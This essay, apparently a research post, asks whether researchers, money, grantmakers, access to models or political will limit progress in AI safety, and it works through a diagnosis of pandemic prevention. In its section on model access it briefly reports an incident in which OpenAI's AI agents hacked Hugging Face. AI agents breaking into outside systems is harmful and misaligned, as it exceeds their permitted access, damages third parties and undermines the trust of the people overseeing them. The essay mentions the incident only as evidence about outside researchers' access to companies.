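Goolsbee's finding supports the claim that money can't quickly buy more researchers, which is the missing premise in the argument that they are the bottleneck. It also shows how one funder can make research more expensive for others. If government projects push up scientists' pay, companies have to pay more for research and do less of it.

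A funder could instead try to attract scientists from other subjects. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied NIH grants that were open only to proposals on particular topics, and found that it takes a lot of money to persuade scientists to change direction even slightly. This suggests that AI safety couldn't easily win over postdocs from other subjects by paying them more. But the paper also found that the grants tended to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

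### Whether each extra researcher adds less

Even if newcomers displace nobody, each one may add less than the one before. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their best-known example is Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a computer chip tends to double about every two years. Keeping this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

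Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of skilled workers. The growth rate stayed about the same while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so productivity fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. That is a decline of about 7% a year, or a halving roughly every ten years.

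The result depends on counting each doubling as the same amount of progress. Going from 2,000 transistors on a chip to 4,000 adds 2,000, while going from one billion to two billion adds a billion. If the second doubling takes 18 times as many researchers, each researcher still adds nearly 28,000 times as many transistors. Neither measure is quite right, because a transistor is worth far less today than in 1971, and a doubling may be worth more.

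Bloom and colleagues found a similar decline for the whole American economy, using total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amount of labour and capital can't explain. The writer Alexey Guzey objects that this is a poor measure of new ideas because it also changes for reasons largely unrelated to research. The objection doesn't apply to the chip example, which uses a physical count.

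Adding researchers can still be worthwhile when each one achieves less than earlier recruits did. If chip companies had kept their research teams at their 1971 size, progress would have been much slower. Work on AI risk may be similar. Because researchers have to make increasingly capable systems safe, the field could need more people every year just to stop the danger from growing.

Two common explanations for diminishing returns are that researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first and that people working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. Both should matter less in a field with about a thousand people and a short history than in chip design, unless most newcomers crowd into the same few topics.

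### When newcomers add and when they displace

The émigré chemists and mathematicians were both highly skilled, so ability doesn't explain why the effects were so different. One likely reason is that the number of inventors in American chemistry could grow, while universities had a nearly fixed number of posts for mathematicians.

The effect of newcomers also depends on what they know. Americans who worked on the same problems as the Soviet mathematicians lost the most. Those whose work overlapped least published more than expected. The chemists often went into fields where American research was weak, so they had fewer local rivals and more to teach.

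The results for mathematics are therefore consistent with a shortage of posts rather than a lack of useful work. Adding both posts and mathematicians would have been worth more than adding either alone. If American universities had created enough extra posts for the émigrés, and the Americans had published as much as predicted, the total would have been about 9,850 papers a year, 4% more than without the émigrés.

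What a newcomer adds depends on four things: the newcomer's own work, any change in colleagues' work, the work lost when the newcomer displaces someone else, and whatever the displaced person does instead. If a newcomer does ten units of useful work, helps colleagues do one more, and displaces someone who would have done seven, the field gains four units. If the displaced person then does five units of useful work elsewhere, society gains nine.

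The displaced person's next job could also increase the risk. In AI safety, someone who fails to get a post may join a team that makes AI systems more capable. People disagree about whether this does harm, but a study that counted only safety research would leave out any harm it did.

### How far this applies to AI safety

The number of jobs is more flexible in AI safety than it was in American mathematics, because funders can pay for new organisations. But the number of people who can supervise others is limited. Many beginners arriving at once could therefore have much the same effect as the Soviet mathematicians did, because each person who gets a supervisor would leave someone else without one. A few experienced people with skills the field lacks are more likely to have an effect like that of the chemists, especially if they can direct others.

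Comparisons with AI safety are risky because its current influx is much larger relative to the size of the field. The 336 Soviet émigrés added about 1.5% to the number of active mathematicians in the United States. AI safety fellowships expect to graduate about twice as many people in 2026 as worked in the field full-time in 2025. Soviet émigrés added 12% to the number of mathematicians in Israel, which is still a much smaller increase, and the estimated effect on Israeli mathematicians was too imprecise to tell whether they had lost out.

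Timing is another difference. The émigré chemists had their greatest effect after about two decades. If the most dangerous AI systems arrive within a few years, newcomers who take that long to build up a field will be too late to help.

Nobody has done a comparable study of AI safety, mainly because the number of researchers has not changed sharply for reasons unrelated to the field's prospects. Funding, public interest and the abilities of AI systems have all grown along with the number of researchers. The closest thing to an outside shock came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and its charitable fund, a large supporter of AI safety, abruptly stopped making grants. But OpenAI released ChatGPT later that month, and the surge of interest that followed would make it very hard to isolate the effect of the lost money.

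AI safety also lacks suitable records. Moser and colleagues used nearly 1.4 million patents, and the 2019 study of scientists' deaths used a medical database that sorts papers by subject. AI safety researchers publish much of their work as blog posts or keep it inside companies, and some of the most important results may be changes to a company's practices or a country's laws. Follow-ups of training programmes can show what participants went on to do, but not whether the field made faster progress because of them.

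A funder could run its own experiment. It might choose 30 research projects that could all use more help and draw lots to decide which ten get an extra researcher for two years, which ten get an extra research manager for two years and which ten get nothing. If each extra person cost $300,000 a year, the experiment would cost $12 million. At the end, experts who didn't know which projects had received help would judge the results.

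With ten projects in each group, the experiment could detect only large differences, but a true bottleneck ought to produce one. The funder would also need to find out where the extra people had come from. If most had left other safety projects, the experiment would show the benefit of moving researchers between projects and overstate the benefit of having more of them.

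## Checking whether something else binds first: money, grantmakers, access and political will

A researcher who could help reduce AI risk still needs someone to pay for the work and, often, access to the most advanced models. The findings do little good unless companies or governments act on them. So even if good researchers are scarce, something else may limit progress more. The tests for a shortage of researchers also apply to these other inputs. If money were the bottleneck, for example, more of it should noticeably speed up progress, and people should be going to some trouble to manage without it.

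### How much money there is

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser expected it to direct about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI grants that year and to advise dozens of other funders. A Coefficient Giving hiring notice from the same spring has a figure of about $1 billion for AI safety and catastrophic biological risks combined, so the sum for AI alone may be smaller.

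Either way, that is a lot of money for a small field. If about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety, $1 billion comes to roughly $700,000 each, and many of them work for companies or governments and don't need grants. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for a single technical safety lab, Redwood Research. Kairos received $50 million over two years to bring people into the field.

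In the interview *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger said that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The figure comes from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. The model assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI both go public, and that donors then spend about 10% of their charitable assets each year.

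That spending rate is high. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the political theorist Rob Reich points out that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year. $400 billion in charitable assets would produce $6 billion a year at 1.5%, or $20 billion at 5%, the minimum for American private foundations. Reich also thinks the projection could be too low, because people who expect AI to transform the world within a decade have a reason to hurry. Berger agrees that the range is wide. The $40 billion would also cover every cause, from malaria to local food banks, so AI safety would get only part of it.

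Half of the condition is now met, because Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three ways some of this wealth could reach charities. The values below use the closing price on 23 November.

| Channel | Approximate value | What could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has announced no timetable for giving the money away |
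| Employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts | $70 billion | Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days |
| The seven founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $118 billion | The pledges aren't legally binding, and the founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year |

Each $1 change in the share price changes the value of the first two channels by about $1.6 billion. Shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $87.64 two trading days later, which reduced that value by more than $15 billion. None of this money had reached AI safety groups by the end of November.

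### Why money can still be scarce

*We need unhobbled donors*, an essay published before the listing by someone who works on AI safety policy and communications, argues that the new money will arrive too late for some work. It predicts that money arriving after the 2026 midterm elections will have much less influence on American AI policy. Most Anthropic employees could not sell their shares until months after those elections. Funders can also be slow to grant money they already have, and good projects often wait three to six months for a decision.

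Money also comes with restrictions. Most AI safety funding is tax-deductible in the United States, which limits how much of it can pay for lobbying. A donor can give at most $7,000 directly to a candidate's campaign, so a billionaire can give no more than a well-paid engineer. Organisations that scrutinise AI companies also need to stay independent of them. According to the essay, METR can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

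A funder's preferences can have the same effect as a legal limit. In a discussion on *lukeprog's quick takes*, one participant argued that if Good Ventures won't fund right-of-centre policy work, it should say so. Someone who cares about such work might then earn money to fund it instead of doing it themselves. In a field with one dominant funder, the choice between research and earning to give can depend on what that funder won't fund.

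An estimate by Coefficient Giving gives a rough measure of how much these restrictions matter. It estimates that it can usually offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants, so $1 million from a more flexible donor would do as much good as another $2 million to $5 million from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving is trying to attract such donors, so it has a reason to make the opportunities sound good. But an organisation trying to exaggerate its own usefulness would be unlikely to say that its main funder's marginal grants are so much less cost-effective.

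The supply of money also depends heavily on AI companies' share prices. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on how highly investors value the companies being examined. If those valuations collapsed, groups that had expanded expecting donations could have more researchers than they could pay.

A general lack of money is probably not the bottleneck in 2026 for established technical groups that Coefficient Giving likes. But lobbying, political campaigns and watchdogs that need independent funding don't get much more money just because charitable foundations have more to spend.

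### The dispute over grantmakers

Many people who work for funders think the limit is the number of grantmakers. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide spend their time investigating and recommending AI safety grants, though Hazell spent twenty minutes on this estimate and had low confidence in it. If 50 people direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for about $20 million.

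Hazell had recently left Coefficient Giving, where staff regularly rejected or delayed plausibly good proposals because they had no time to examine them. The organization also paused an open call for AI governance proposals, partly to give staff more time to create new projects. Hazell argues that more grantmakers would also attract more money, because donors give more readily when someone can find good uses for it.

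Muehlhauser made the boldest version of the claim in May, arguing that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Without that grantmaker, the money would usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving often hires fewer people in a round than it wanted.

The post was a job advert, and moving $30 million isn't the same as adding $30 million of value. If the money would otherwise be spent a year later, the grantmaker's contribution is the benefit of spending it sooner. If a year's delay makes grants 20% less useful, the grantmaker adds the equivalent of $6 million, a fifth of the headline figure, minus the cost of employing them. That would still be an excellent hire. The benefit would be larger if delay permanently closed off an opportunity, and smaller if the best proposals got funded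 promptly anyway.

Scott Alexander couldn't see why money should go unspent when good organisations such as Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell wanted it. He pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which temporarily hires people who know the field, sometimes including him, to investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund may be doing harm and should stop.

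Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good organisation might still lack money:

- It wants funders other than Coefficient Giving, and their money is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.
- Its needs have grown since its last grant, and Coefficient Giving can't reassess every group every few months.
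- Its request is waiting for someone to examine it.

Only the last two reasons point to a shortage of grantmakers. An organisation that needs a different funder is short of independent money, and one that falls below the standard may not be the best use of the next dollar. Julia Wise, another commenter, noted that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of Alexander's five examples, most of them within the past year.

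Muehlhauser also said that most of the new staff's time would go into strategy and "active grantmaking", which means spotting a gap, designing a project to fill it and persuading someone to lead it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly responds to applications, which takes far less time. This explains part of Alexander's puzzle, because creating a new group can be hard even when funding a known one is easy. It doesn't explain why Coefficient Giving couldn't use temporary staff to clear its queue of known groups. Muehlhauser also said he doubted some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's choices because of things he knew about them, so faster grantmaking may lead to worse choices.

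**Are there enough grantmakers?** Marcus Abramovitch tried to check whether grantmakers are scarce, and on his figures they don't appear to be. He divided an estimated 1,400 full-time AI safety workers by about 50 grantmakers and got 28 workers per grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker covers fewer than three organisations. Many of the 1,400 work at AI companies or in government and need no grants, and renewing a grant to a familiar organisation should take little time.

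A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who posts as cb, speaking personally, replied that 1,400 was probably too low. More importantly, cb thought the useful comparison was with people who could work on AI safety if somebody funded them. Grantmakers spend much of their time bringing such people in, and even renewals can involve helping an organisation make plans or find key staff.

Abramovitch wasn't convinced. He answered that the ratio of workers to grantmakers must matter to some extent, because one worker per grantmaker would obviously be absurd. He added that if there is plenty of money but not enough good projects, perhaps grantmakers should start some themselves.

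Neither ratio settles the matter, because a grantmaker who only renews grants might handle thirty organisations, while one who recruits founders might handle three. The comparison that matters is between what one more grantmaker would add and what the same person would achieve by running a project. Abramovitch's suggestion is a useful test because some able grantmakers could do either.

A commenter, Buhl, asked why Coefficient Giving didn't review grants less thoroughly instead of hiring more people to review them. Hazell replied that funders were already less demanding than a year earlier. Whether they should go further depends on how much damage a bad grant does.

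For example, suppose a grantmaker can approve one grant a month after a thorough investigation, or four a month after a quick one. Of the projects approved, 90% are good after a thorough investigation and 70% after a quick one. In a year, the thorough approach funds about 11 good projects and one bad one, while the quick approach funds about 34 good ones and 14 bad ones. If a bad project only wastes money, and money is plentiful, the quick approach is much better. If a bad project does twice as much harm as a good one does good, the thorough approach is better. The two are equally good when a bad project does about 1.7 times as much harm.

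Some AI safety projects, such as a clumsy political campaign that turns lawmakers against the cause, could plausibly do that much harm, but a small research grant to a competent team usually couldn't. This suggests that funders should make low-risk technical grants quickly and save their grantmakers' time for riskier ones.

Coefficient Giving extended its deadline for job applications because it had received too few, but ended up with more than 1,500, according to a rejection email that one applicant posted. Muehlhauser said that it doesn't always hire the runner-up when its first choice declines, because the runner-up may fall below its standard and managers have little time to spare. Commenters replied that if $30 million is really going unspent, it would surely be worth hiring a slightly weaker grantmaker and another manager.

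They have a point, but a grantmaker's mistakes can be costly and hard to spot. Hazell argues that someone can review a researcher's paper before it is shared, whereas a busy manager can't easily check a grant decision. Hazell also concedes that Coefficient Giving has probably hired too slowly. Muehlhauser's team has hired several people straight from university who soon did well, but it can't train many at once without more experienced managers. The shortage of grantmakers may therefore be partly the familiar shortage of people who can supervise others.

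Aaron Scher considered whether more grantmakers would lead to more good projects. He described four situations a funder could face, depending on whether it had many or few strong applicants and a lot of money or a little. He thought AI safety in 2026 had a lot of money but few strong applicants. In that case, extra grantmakers help only if active grantmaking works, and Scher had seen no evidence that justified much confidence in it. He added that nearly every organisation thinks it needs more staff.

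An earlier comment by Peter Favaloro, then a technical grantmaker at the same foundation, supports both sides. He said that a lack of grantmakers had limited the foundation's technical grants too much, but that when it looked for missed opportunities, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

The best evidence that more grantmakers help is Coefficient Giving's own growth. Its technical safety team roughly tripled in about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to $140 million in 2025. The team thought impact per dollar had stayed about the same, which is what one would expect if grantmakers had been the bottleneck. However, the team was judging its own grants, many of them too recent to have shown results, and demand for safety research was growing anyway. A larger team also spends more almost by definition, so higher spending doesn't show whether progress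 on AI risk sped up.

Coefficient Giving could test this more directly by following up on proposals it turned down only for lack of time. If some of them found other funders and did well, a shortage of grantmakers was holding back good work. It could also publish a list of the projects it set out to create through active grantmaking, including those that never found a founder or soon failed. Outsiders now mostly hear about successes such as MATS, which received its first $250,000 from the foundation in 2019, when it was a side project by some Stanford students. Hazell says many of the most impressive other examples are too sensitive to describe.

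For now, it is reasonable to think that more grantmakers would help, especially experienced ones who can find founders, but there is much less reason to think that grantmakers are scarcer than the founders and managers they are looking for.

### Access to the strongest models

Funding doesn't give outside researchers a right to study a company's unreleased models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic didn't release the model to the public at first. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant independent researchers could study the model only with Anthropic's permission.

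Even when researchers have funding, their access can depend on a company's invitation, as an incident in July showed. Over several days, a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two main outside organisations to analyse the breach, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate. Berger told Smith that expertise like Redwood's clearly would not exist without philanthropic support. Donors had funded that expertise before the breach, but OpenAI decided when to use it and whom to ask.

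This is only one case, but it partly counts against the idea that access is the bottleneck. When a serious problem arose, the company let outsiders in, and it needed people who already knew what to look for. Without Redwood, that access would have been less useful. Expertise and access each made the other more useful here, so a funder who can supply only one should consider how likely the other is to be available.

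Researchers who leave universities for AI companies give up some independence, which suggests that they value early access to new models, although better pay is another reason to go. A better way to measure the value of access would be to ask independent groups whether they would prefer another researcher or six months' early access to a leading company's best model. A group that studies how the newest models behave might well choose access, while one that works on mathematical theory would have little use for it.

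Government institutes could get around the problem if companies gave them access that others don't get. But Berger says these institutes have struggled to keep their staff. An institute with access but too few experts to use it would need researchers more than a non-profit with plenty of experts and no access.

A group that relies on a company for early access is less independent, even if it takes no money from the company, because it has a reason not to criticise the company too harshly. Adding researchers wouldn't remove that pressure, but a law guaranteeing access to qualified outsiders might, so access is partly a political problem.

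### Adoption and political will

Research on AI risk can also have little effect because nobody uses it. Coefficient Giving says that national AI safety institutes have adopted tests it funded for biological and cybersecurity risks, so governments evidently can use that kind of research. But using a test is much easier than acting on an alarming result, which might mean delaying a valuable product.

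The most drastic measure that governments had not agreed to by December 2026 was an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Greg Colbourn, replying to Hazell in April 2026, argued that only a ban could prevent catastrophe and that grantmakers spend far too little on campaigning for one. If he is right, the main shortage is of political will, and a hundred more technical researchers would do little to supply it.

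However, a ban isn't a clear example of a known solution that lacks only political support, because many experts think it would be unwise or impossible to enforce. Muehlhauser's list of projects that still need someone to start them includes technology for checking whether countries and companies are keeping to an agreement. Governments might be more willing to sign an agreement if they could verify that others were obeying it. In that case, engineers who worked on verification would help to create the political will that seemed to be the bottleneck.

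Muehlhauser's list also included a credible public scorecard of AI companies' safety practices and more specialised independent auditors. Both are less controversial than a ban, and neither requires a scientific breakthrough. A scorecard needs a founder, money from people the companies can't influence, and enough public attention for a bad score to matter. This is some evidence that, at least for this kind of work, other things are scarcer than new ideas.

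Money can buy some political influence. Canelakes reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. But an AI company has its own interests in how governments regulate AI, so its donations can't fully replace independent ones. Even the richest donor can't provide a successful programme to everyone forever, Reich argues in the Asterisk conversation, so the programme has to spread through markets or, more likely, through government. Berger thinks donors should build up technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, partly because regulators could later hire the people who have it.

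A sudden rise in public concern, for example after an accident, can help show whether political will is the bottleneck. If lawmakers quickly pass proposals that had been ready for years, a lack of research wasn't holding those proposals back. If they want to act but nobody can tell them which rules would work, policy researchers were scarcer than they seemed. Either can happen, depending on the law, so it would help to record in advance which proposals are ready.

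### Different limits for technical research and governance

Technical research and governance have different bottlenecks. A technical group can often make progress with money, good staff and publicly available models. Governance work has no effect until somebody with power acts on it, and much of the field's money can't pay for the lobbying that might persuade them to.

| Candidate | Evidence that it limits progress | Evidence against | Technical research it limits | Governance work it limits |
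|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Grants are slow; flexible donors have opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones | About $1 billion in grants in 2026, with more likely to come | New or unusual projects; testing groups that can't take AI companies' money | Lobbying, election campaigns, watchdogs, work that large funders avoid |
| Grantmakers | Good proposals wait or get rejected; grants grew as Coefficient Giving's technical team did | More than 1,500 people applied; temporary staff can make some grants; few strong projects are ready to start | New organisations; groups waiting for a renewal | New organisations; areas that no funder has examined closely |
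| Access to models | Companies control unreleased models; researchers move to companies partly to use them | OpenAI let outsiders investigate a serious breach; much research needs only public models | Tests of the newest models and studies of how they work inside | Audits and investigations of companies |
| Adoption by companies | Acting on a safety finding can delay a product | Some findings are cheap to adopt | Safeguards that make products slower or more expensive | Voluntary standards and scorecards |
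| Political will | Governments haven't agreed on limits to the most dangerous AI | Experts disagree about which limits would work; government institutes have adopted some tests | Little directly, except where researchers need a legal right of access | New laws and international agreements |
| Experienced researchers and managers | Employers report too few people who can lead and supervise | Some posts stay empty because employers set a high standard | Large research programmes; training for beginners | Policy teams that need people with government experience |

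## A worked diagnosis: pandemic prevention

Pandemic prevention is easier to diagnose than AI safety because much of it produces physical products whose arrival dates are public. A vaccine or a mask has to go through basic science, design, testing, manufacture, and stockpiling or distribution, with regulators involved through much of the process. Each stage may lack something different, so the four tests from development economics work better when applied to single stages than to the whole field.

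### Where the time went in 2020

The American company Moderna made one of the first Covid-19 vaccines from messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that cells use as instructions for making a protein. The vaccine causes cells to make the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells, so that the immune system learns to attack it. Most of the dates below come from testimony to Congress by Moderna's president, Stephen Hoge (2021), in *Hearing Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee*. The date of the finished design comes from Moderna's press release *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing*.

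| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine after China shared the virus's genome | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Making the first batch for use in people | 13 January–7 February | 25 |
| Checking the batch and preparing the first trial | 7 February–16 March | 38 |
| Trials in people | 16 March–30 November | 259 |
| Review and authorisation by the US regulator | 30 November–18 December | 18 |

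Trials in people took about three quarters of the 342 days. Ten more scientists working on the design could have saved two days at most.

In Moderna's largest trial, half of the 30,000 volunteers got the vaccine and half got a placebo. Researchers then waited for enough of them to catch Covid-19 to compare the two groups. Suppose one in 1,000 unvaccinated people falls ill each week. Among 15,000 unvaccinated people, there would be 15 cases a week, so reaching 150 would take ten weeks. Doubling the number of volunteers would halve that wait, but it wouldn't shorten the six weeks before counting starts, because the doses were four weeks apart and the main result left out cases that began less than two weeks after the second dose.

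Money also let companies overlap their trials. A developer normally waits for good results from a small trial before paying for a larger one. *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*, a review of research during the pandemic, credits American government spending with letting some trial phases run in parallel. BARDA, the US agency that pays to develop medical defences, promised Moderna up to $483 million in April and up to $471.6 million more in July. Moderna finished recruiting for a 600-person trial on 8 July and began its 30,000-person trial the same month.

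Unlike Moderna, Pfizer took no American government money for its trials, though it did have a large advance order. The US authorised the vaccine it had developed with the German company BioNTech a week before Moderna's. Pfizer could afford to lose the money, so it didn't need a government to take the risk, but Moderna had never sold a product and probably did need that help.

Once regulators had authorised the vaccine, manufacturing became the bottleneck. Moderna had delivered 17.8 million doses by the end of 2020, enough to give two doses to fewer than 9 million people, or under 3% of Americans. By February 2021, one limit was how fast its contractor could fill vials. Moderna proposed putting up to 15 doses in each vial instead of ten, so that a line filling 100,000 vials a day could produce 1.5 million doses instead of 1 million. Moderna's effort to get around this limit is good evidence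 that it was holding back production. Hoge added that production sped up as staff gained experience, so skilled people were valuable at this stage too, though they were factory workers rather than researchers.

By that summer, the United States had more doses than people willing to take them, so more factories would have done little for Americans. But many poorer countries were still waiting for doses.

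### The years behind a two-day design

The two-day design depended on years of earlier work. Moderna had been developing coronavirus vaccines since 2015 and started building its own factory in 2016. In the two years before the pandemic, it made more than 100 batches of mRNA for human trials. Government and university scientists had studied MERS, a related virus, and found a way to hold the spike protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, which produces a better immune response. They applied the same change to the new virus within a day of seeing its genome. The tiny fat particles that carry the mRNA into cells also took decades of engineering, according to *Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era*.

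This work saved far more time than anyone could have saved in January 2020. The older method of producing a vaccine protein in cells typically takes more than a year to reach the stage Moderna reached in 25 days. An extra mRNA researcher in 2010 might therefore have been worth much more than one in 2020.

However, the Chinese company Sinopharm used a much older technique, growing the virus and killing it, and China approved its vaccine at the end of December 2020. Without mRNA, the world would still have had a vaccine at about the same time, though a less effective one. Sinopharm reported 79% protection, compared with 94% for Moderna, so the years of mRNA research may have done more for the quality of the vaccines than for their speed.

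The field may not have lacked researchers in those years, either. Katalin Karikó, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work that made the mRNA vaccines possible, couldn't win grants for it in the 1990s, and the University of Pennsylvania demoted her. This is a single famous case, and nobody knows how many similar proposals deserved rejection. But it suggests that the field lacked funders who could recognise good work as much as it lacked scientists.

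The work later took a lot of money. Moderna raised more than $5 billion from investors and partners in its first ten years, compared with about $58 million in government grants before the pandemic. BioNTech lost about €180 million in 2019, according to *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*. A shortage of researchers may well have limited progress a decade before Covid-19, but only in companies that had already found patient investors.

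### Vaccines in 100 days

In 2021 the G7 countries backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took 65 days to get from the virus's genome to its first volunteer. That pace would leave 35 days for everything else, including the 28 days between the vaccine's two doses.

Faster design can't close this gap, so much of the testing has to happen before the outbreak. Researchers could develop and test a prototype vaccine for each of the 25 or so virus families known to infect people. Regulators could then judge a new vaccine partly by what they already knew about a closely related one. Trial sites and factories would also have to stay ready between pandemics. Developing the prototypes requires vaccine researchers, while keeping factories ready requires continued funding, even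 in years without an outbreak.

American research doesn't cover the virus families evenly. In *National Institutes of Health Funding for RNA Vaccine Research*, Chandrabhatla, Narahari and colleagues (2026) found 178 active grants worth $1.65 billion in total. Of the 75 that dealt with viruses, 53 were about Covid-19 or HIV. Six grants worth $11 million covered influenza, which has caused several pandemics. Two grants, worth $170 million together, covered some less-studied families. A shortage of people who know those families could explain the pattern, but so could funders' priorities after Covid-19.

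In August 2025, the US health department said it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects run by BARDA, worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that such vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections like influenza and Covid-19. Many vaccine scientists disagreed because the vaccines had greatly reduced severe illness. In Moderna's large trial, nobody who got the vaccine had a severe case.

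Whoever was right, a lack of researchers wasn't why the government stopped these projects, and another scientist wouldn't have helped a project that was about to close. But a political decision can cause a shortage later if the projects' researchers leave the field. If a future government restored the money, it might struggle to replace them, as German universities did after 1933.

### Respirators without a buyer

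Even a vaccine that arrived in 100 days would leave people unprotected for the first three months. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, wants to prepare simple physical defences that work against almost any pathogen. The first he described to 80,000 Hours in 2025 was the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubbery mask with replaceable filters. A good one keeps out about 99% of particles. If two people wear respirators that also filter the air they breathe out, only about one particle in 10,000 gets from one person to the other.

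These respirators already exist. Estimates of how many Americans would have to leave home to keep power, water and hospitals running range from 12 million to 45 million. At $50 each, 40 million respirators would cost $2 billion. The US government bought about 2.7 million in 2023 and 2024, or 7% of 40 million.

Some useful questions are still open. Snyder-Beattie says the masks last 20 years in storage, but manufacturers typically recommend about five. A $50 mask costs $2.50 a year if it lasts 20 years and $10 a year if it lasts five, so a cheap study of old masks could change the estimated annual cost of a stockpile fourfold. Designers might also bring the price down, and nobody is sure how consistently people would wear the masks when frightened. But a few engineers and testers could work on these questions, and a government could start buying before they finish.

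The main thing missing is a buyer. Hospitals have little reason to store masks for a disaster that may never come, so manufacturers have little reason to improve them. Technologies for Pandemic Defense, a small advocacy group, has campaigned for an advance market commitment, in which the government promises to buy a product if somebody makes one that meets its requirements. For example, a promise to buy 40 million masks at $20 each would cost taxpayers nothing if every design failed and $800 million if one succeeded. The promise would give companies a reason to hire the engineers themselves.

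Philanthropists could also buy a stockpile. Coefficient Giving has funded ProEquip, which is working on one for essential workers. In the 2025 interview, Snyder-Beattie said that the respirator project had perhaps three full-time staff and an interim chief executive. The roles it wanted to fill were outside biology: a permanent chief executive and people who knew manufacturing, product design and communications.

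### Early warning from sewage

Most disease surveillance looks for known pathogens. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can also detect new ones. In their 2022 list *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)*, Snyder-Beattie and Alley proposed sequencing samples from volunteer travellers. They thought that even 100 samples a day would help in some scenarios, and that the right team could run such a system for less than $50 million a year. If one traveller in 1,000 were infected, 100 daily samples would include an infected person about once every ten days.

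Sewage from a city or an airport covers many more people per sample, but any one virus makes up a tiny share of what is in it. Researchers still need to find out how much sequencing it takes to spot a rare virus, and how to recognise an unfamiliar one without constant false alarms.

If infections double every three days, they grow tenfold in about ten days. A method that can detect a virus when one person in 10,000 is infected, rather than one in 1,000, therefore gives about ten days' more warning. Processing ten times as many samples might provide a similar gain. This makes research and money partial substitutes, and the better investment depends on the price of sequencing.

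The early-detection system that Snyder-Beattie described had only 10 to 12 people working on it in 2025. He said it needed specialists in laboratory work and genetic data analysis, but also people with experience in logistics or government. One good scientist could make a large difference on such a small team, so researchers are more plausibly a bottleneck here than they are for respirators.

Extra warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. The United States declared a national emergency over Covid-19 on 13 March 2020, 62 days after China had shared the genome. Officials didn't know in January how easily the virus spread, so some of the delay was unavoidable. Still, the full delay was six times as long as the ten days of warning that a tenfold improvement in detection would add. Governments could decide in advance which findings would trigger border testing or the release of masks. That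 work would need lawyers and officials more than biologists.

### Ultraviolet light that still needs trials

Engineers have known for decades that ultraviolet light kills germs. Older lamps can hurt skin and eyes, so installers usually point them at the air near the ceiling. A newer type, far-UVC, uses a shorter wavelength that barely gets past the outer layer of the skin and eyes, so it could shine throughout a room while people are in it.

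Researchers have more left to discover here than with respirators. They need better evidence on the lamps' long-term safety, the ozone they produce, and how many infections they prevent in ordinary buildings. Cheaper and longer-lasting lamps would also help. In *Biosecurity needs engineers and materials scientists*, Bradshaw (2021) argues that too few people with these backgrounds work on physical defences, which protect against many pathogens and involve less dangerous research than most biotechnology.

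Some of the missing evidence is expensive but not scientifically difficult to get. Suppose lamps in an office halve the infections that happen there, but staff catch only a fifth of their infections at work. If 20% of staff would normally fall ill in a winter, the lamps would cut this to 18%. A trial would need about 6,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably, and more in practice because colleagues infect each other. It would need a large budget but only one capable person to run it, so adding physicists wouldn't make up for a lack of money.

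If the lamps work, they will still need buyers. A landlord pays for them, but much of the benefit goes to tenants and to the people those tenants would have infected. Building standards could solve this problem by requiring the lamps, but that would be premature before the trials are done.

### What people in the field say they lack

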